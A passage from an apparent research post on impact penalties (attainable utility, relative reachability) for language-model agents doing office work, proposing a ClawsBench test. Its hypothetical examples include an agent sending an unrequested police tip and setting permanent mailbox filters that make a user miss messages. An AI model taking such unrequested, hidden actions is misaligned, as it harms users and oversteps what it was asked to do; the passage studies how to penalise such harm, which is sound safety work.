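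Neither penalty would handle the police tip well. The agent can achieve much the same things before and after sending it, so its attainable utilities hardly change. Relative reachability over exact states would penalize the tip because the agent can't return to a world without it, but it would penalize every form the user wanted to send for the same reason. Undiscounted relative reachability would give the permanent mailbox filters a penalty of zero because the agent can delete them at any time, even though a user who didn't know about them could go on missing messages. A measure of what people can achieve should detect the filters' effect, provided that it accounts for what the user knows.

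Nobody seems to have tested either of the original penalties on language-model agents doing office work. The text-adventure experiment comes closest, but it is weak evidence because the researchers told the overseers what to look for.

ClawsBench would allow a better test because it can save and restore the exact state of its services. Researchers could carry out an action and a no-op from the same starting point and calculate how much the action changes a few hundred goals, such as "the team can open this file". They could then check whether harmful actions get higher penalties than harmless ones. To justify the extra computation, the penalty would have to catch harm that simple labels miss and still let the agent send the emails its user wants.
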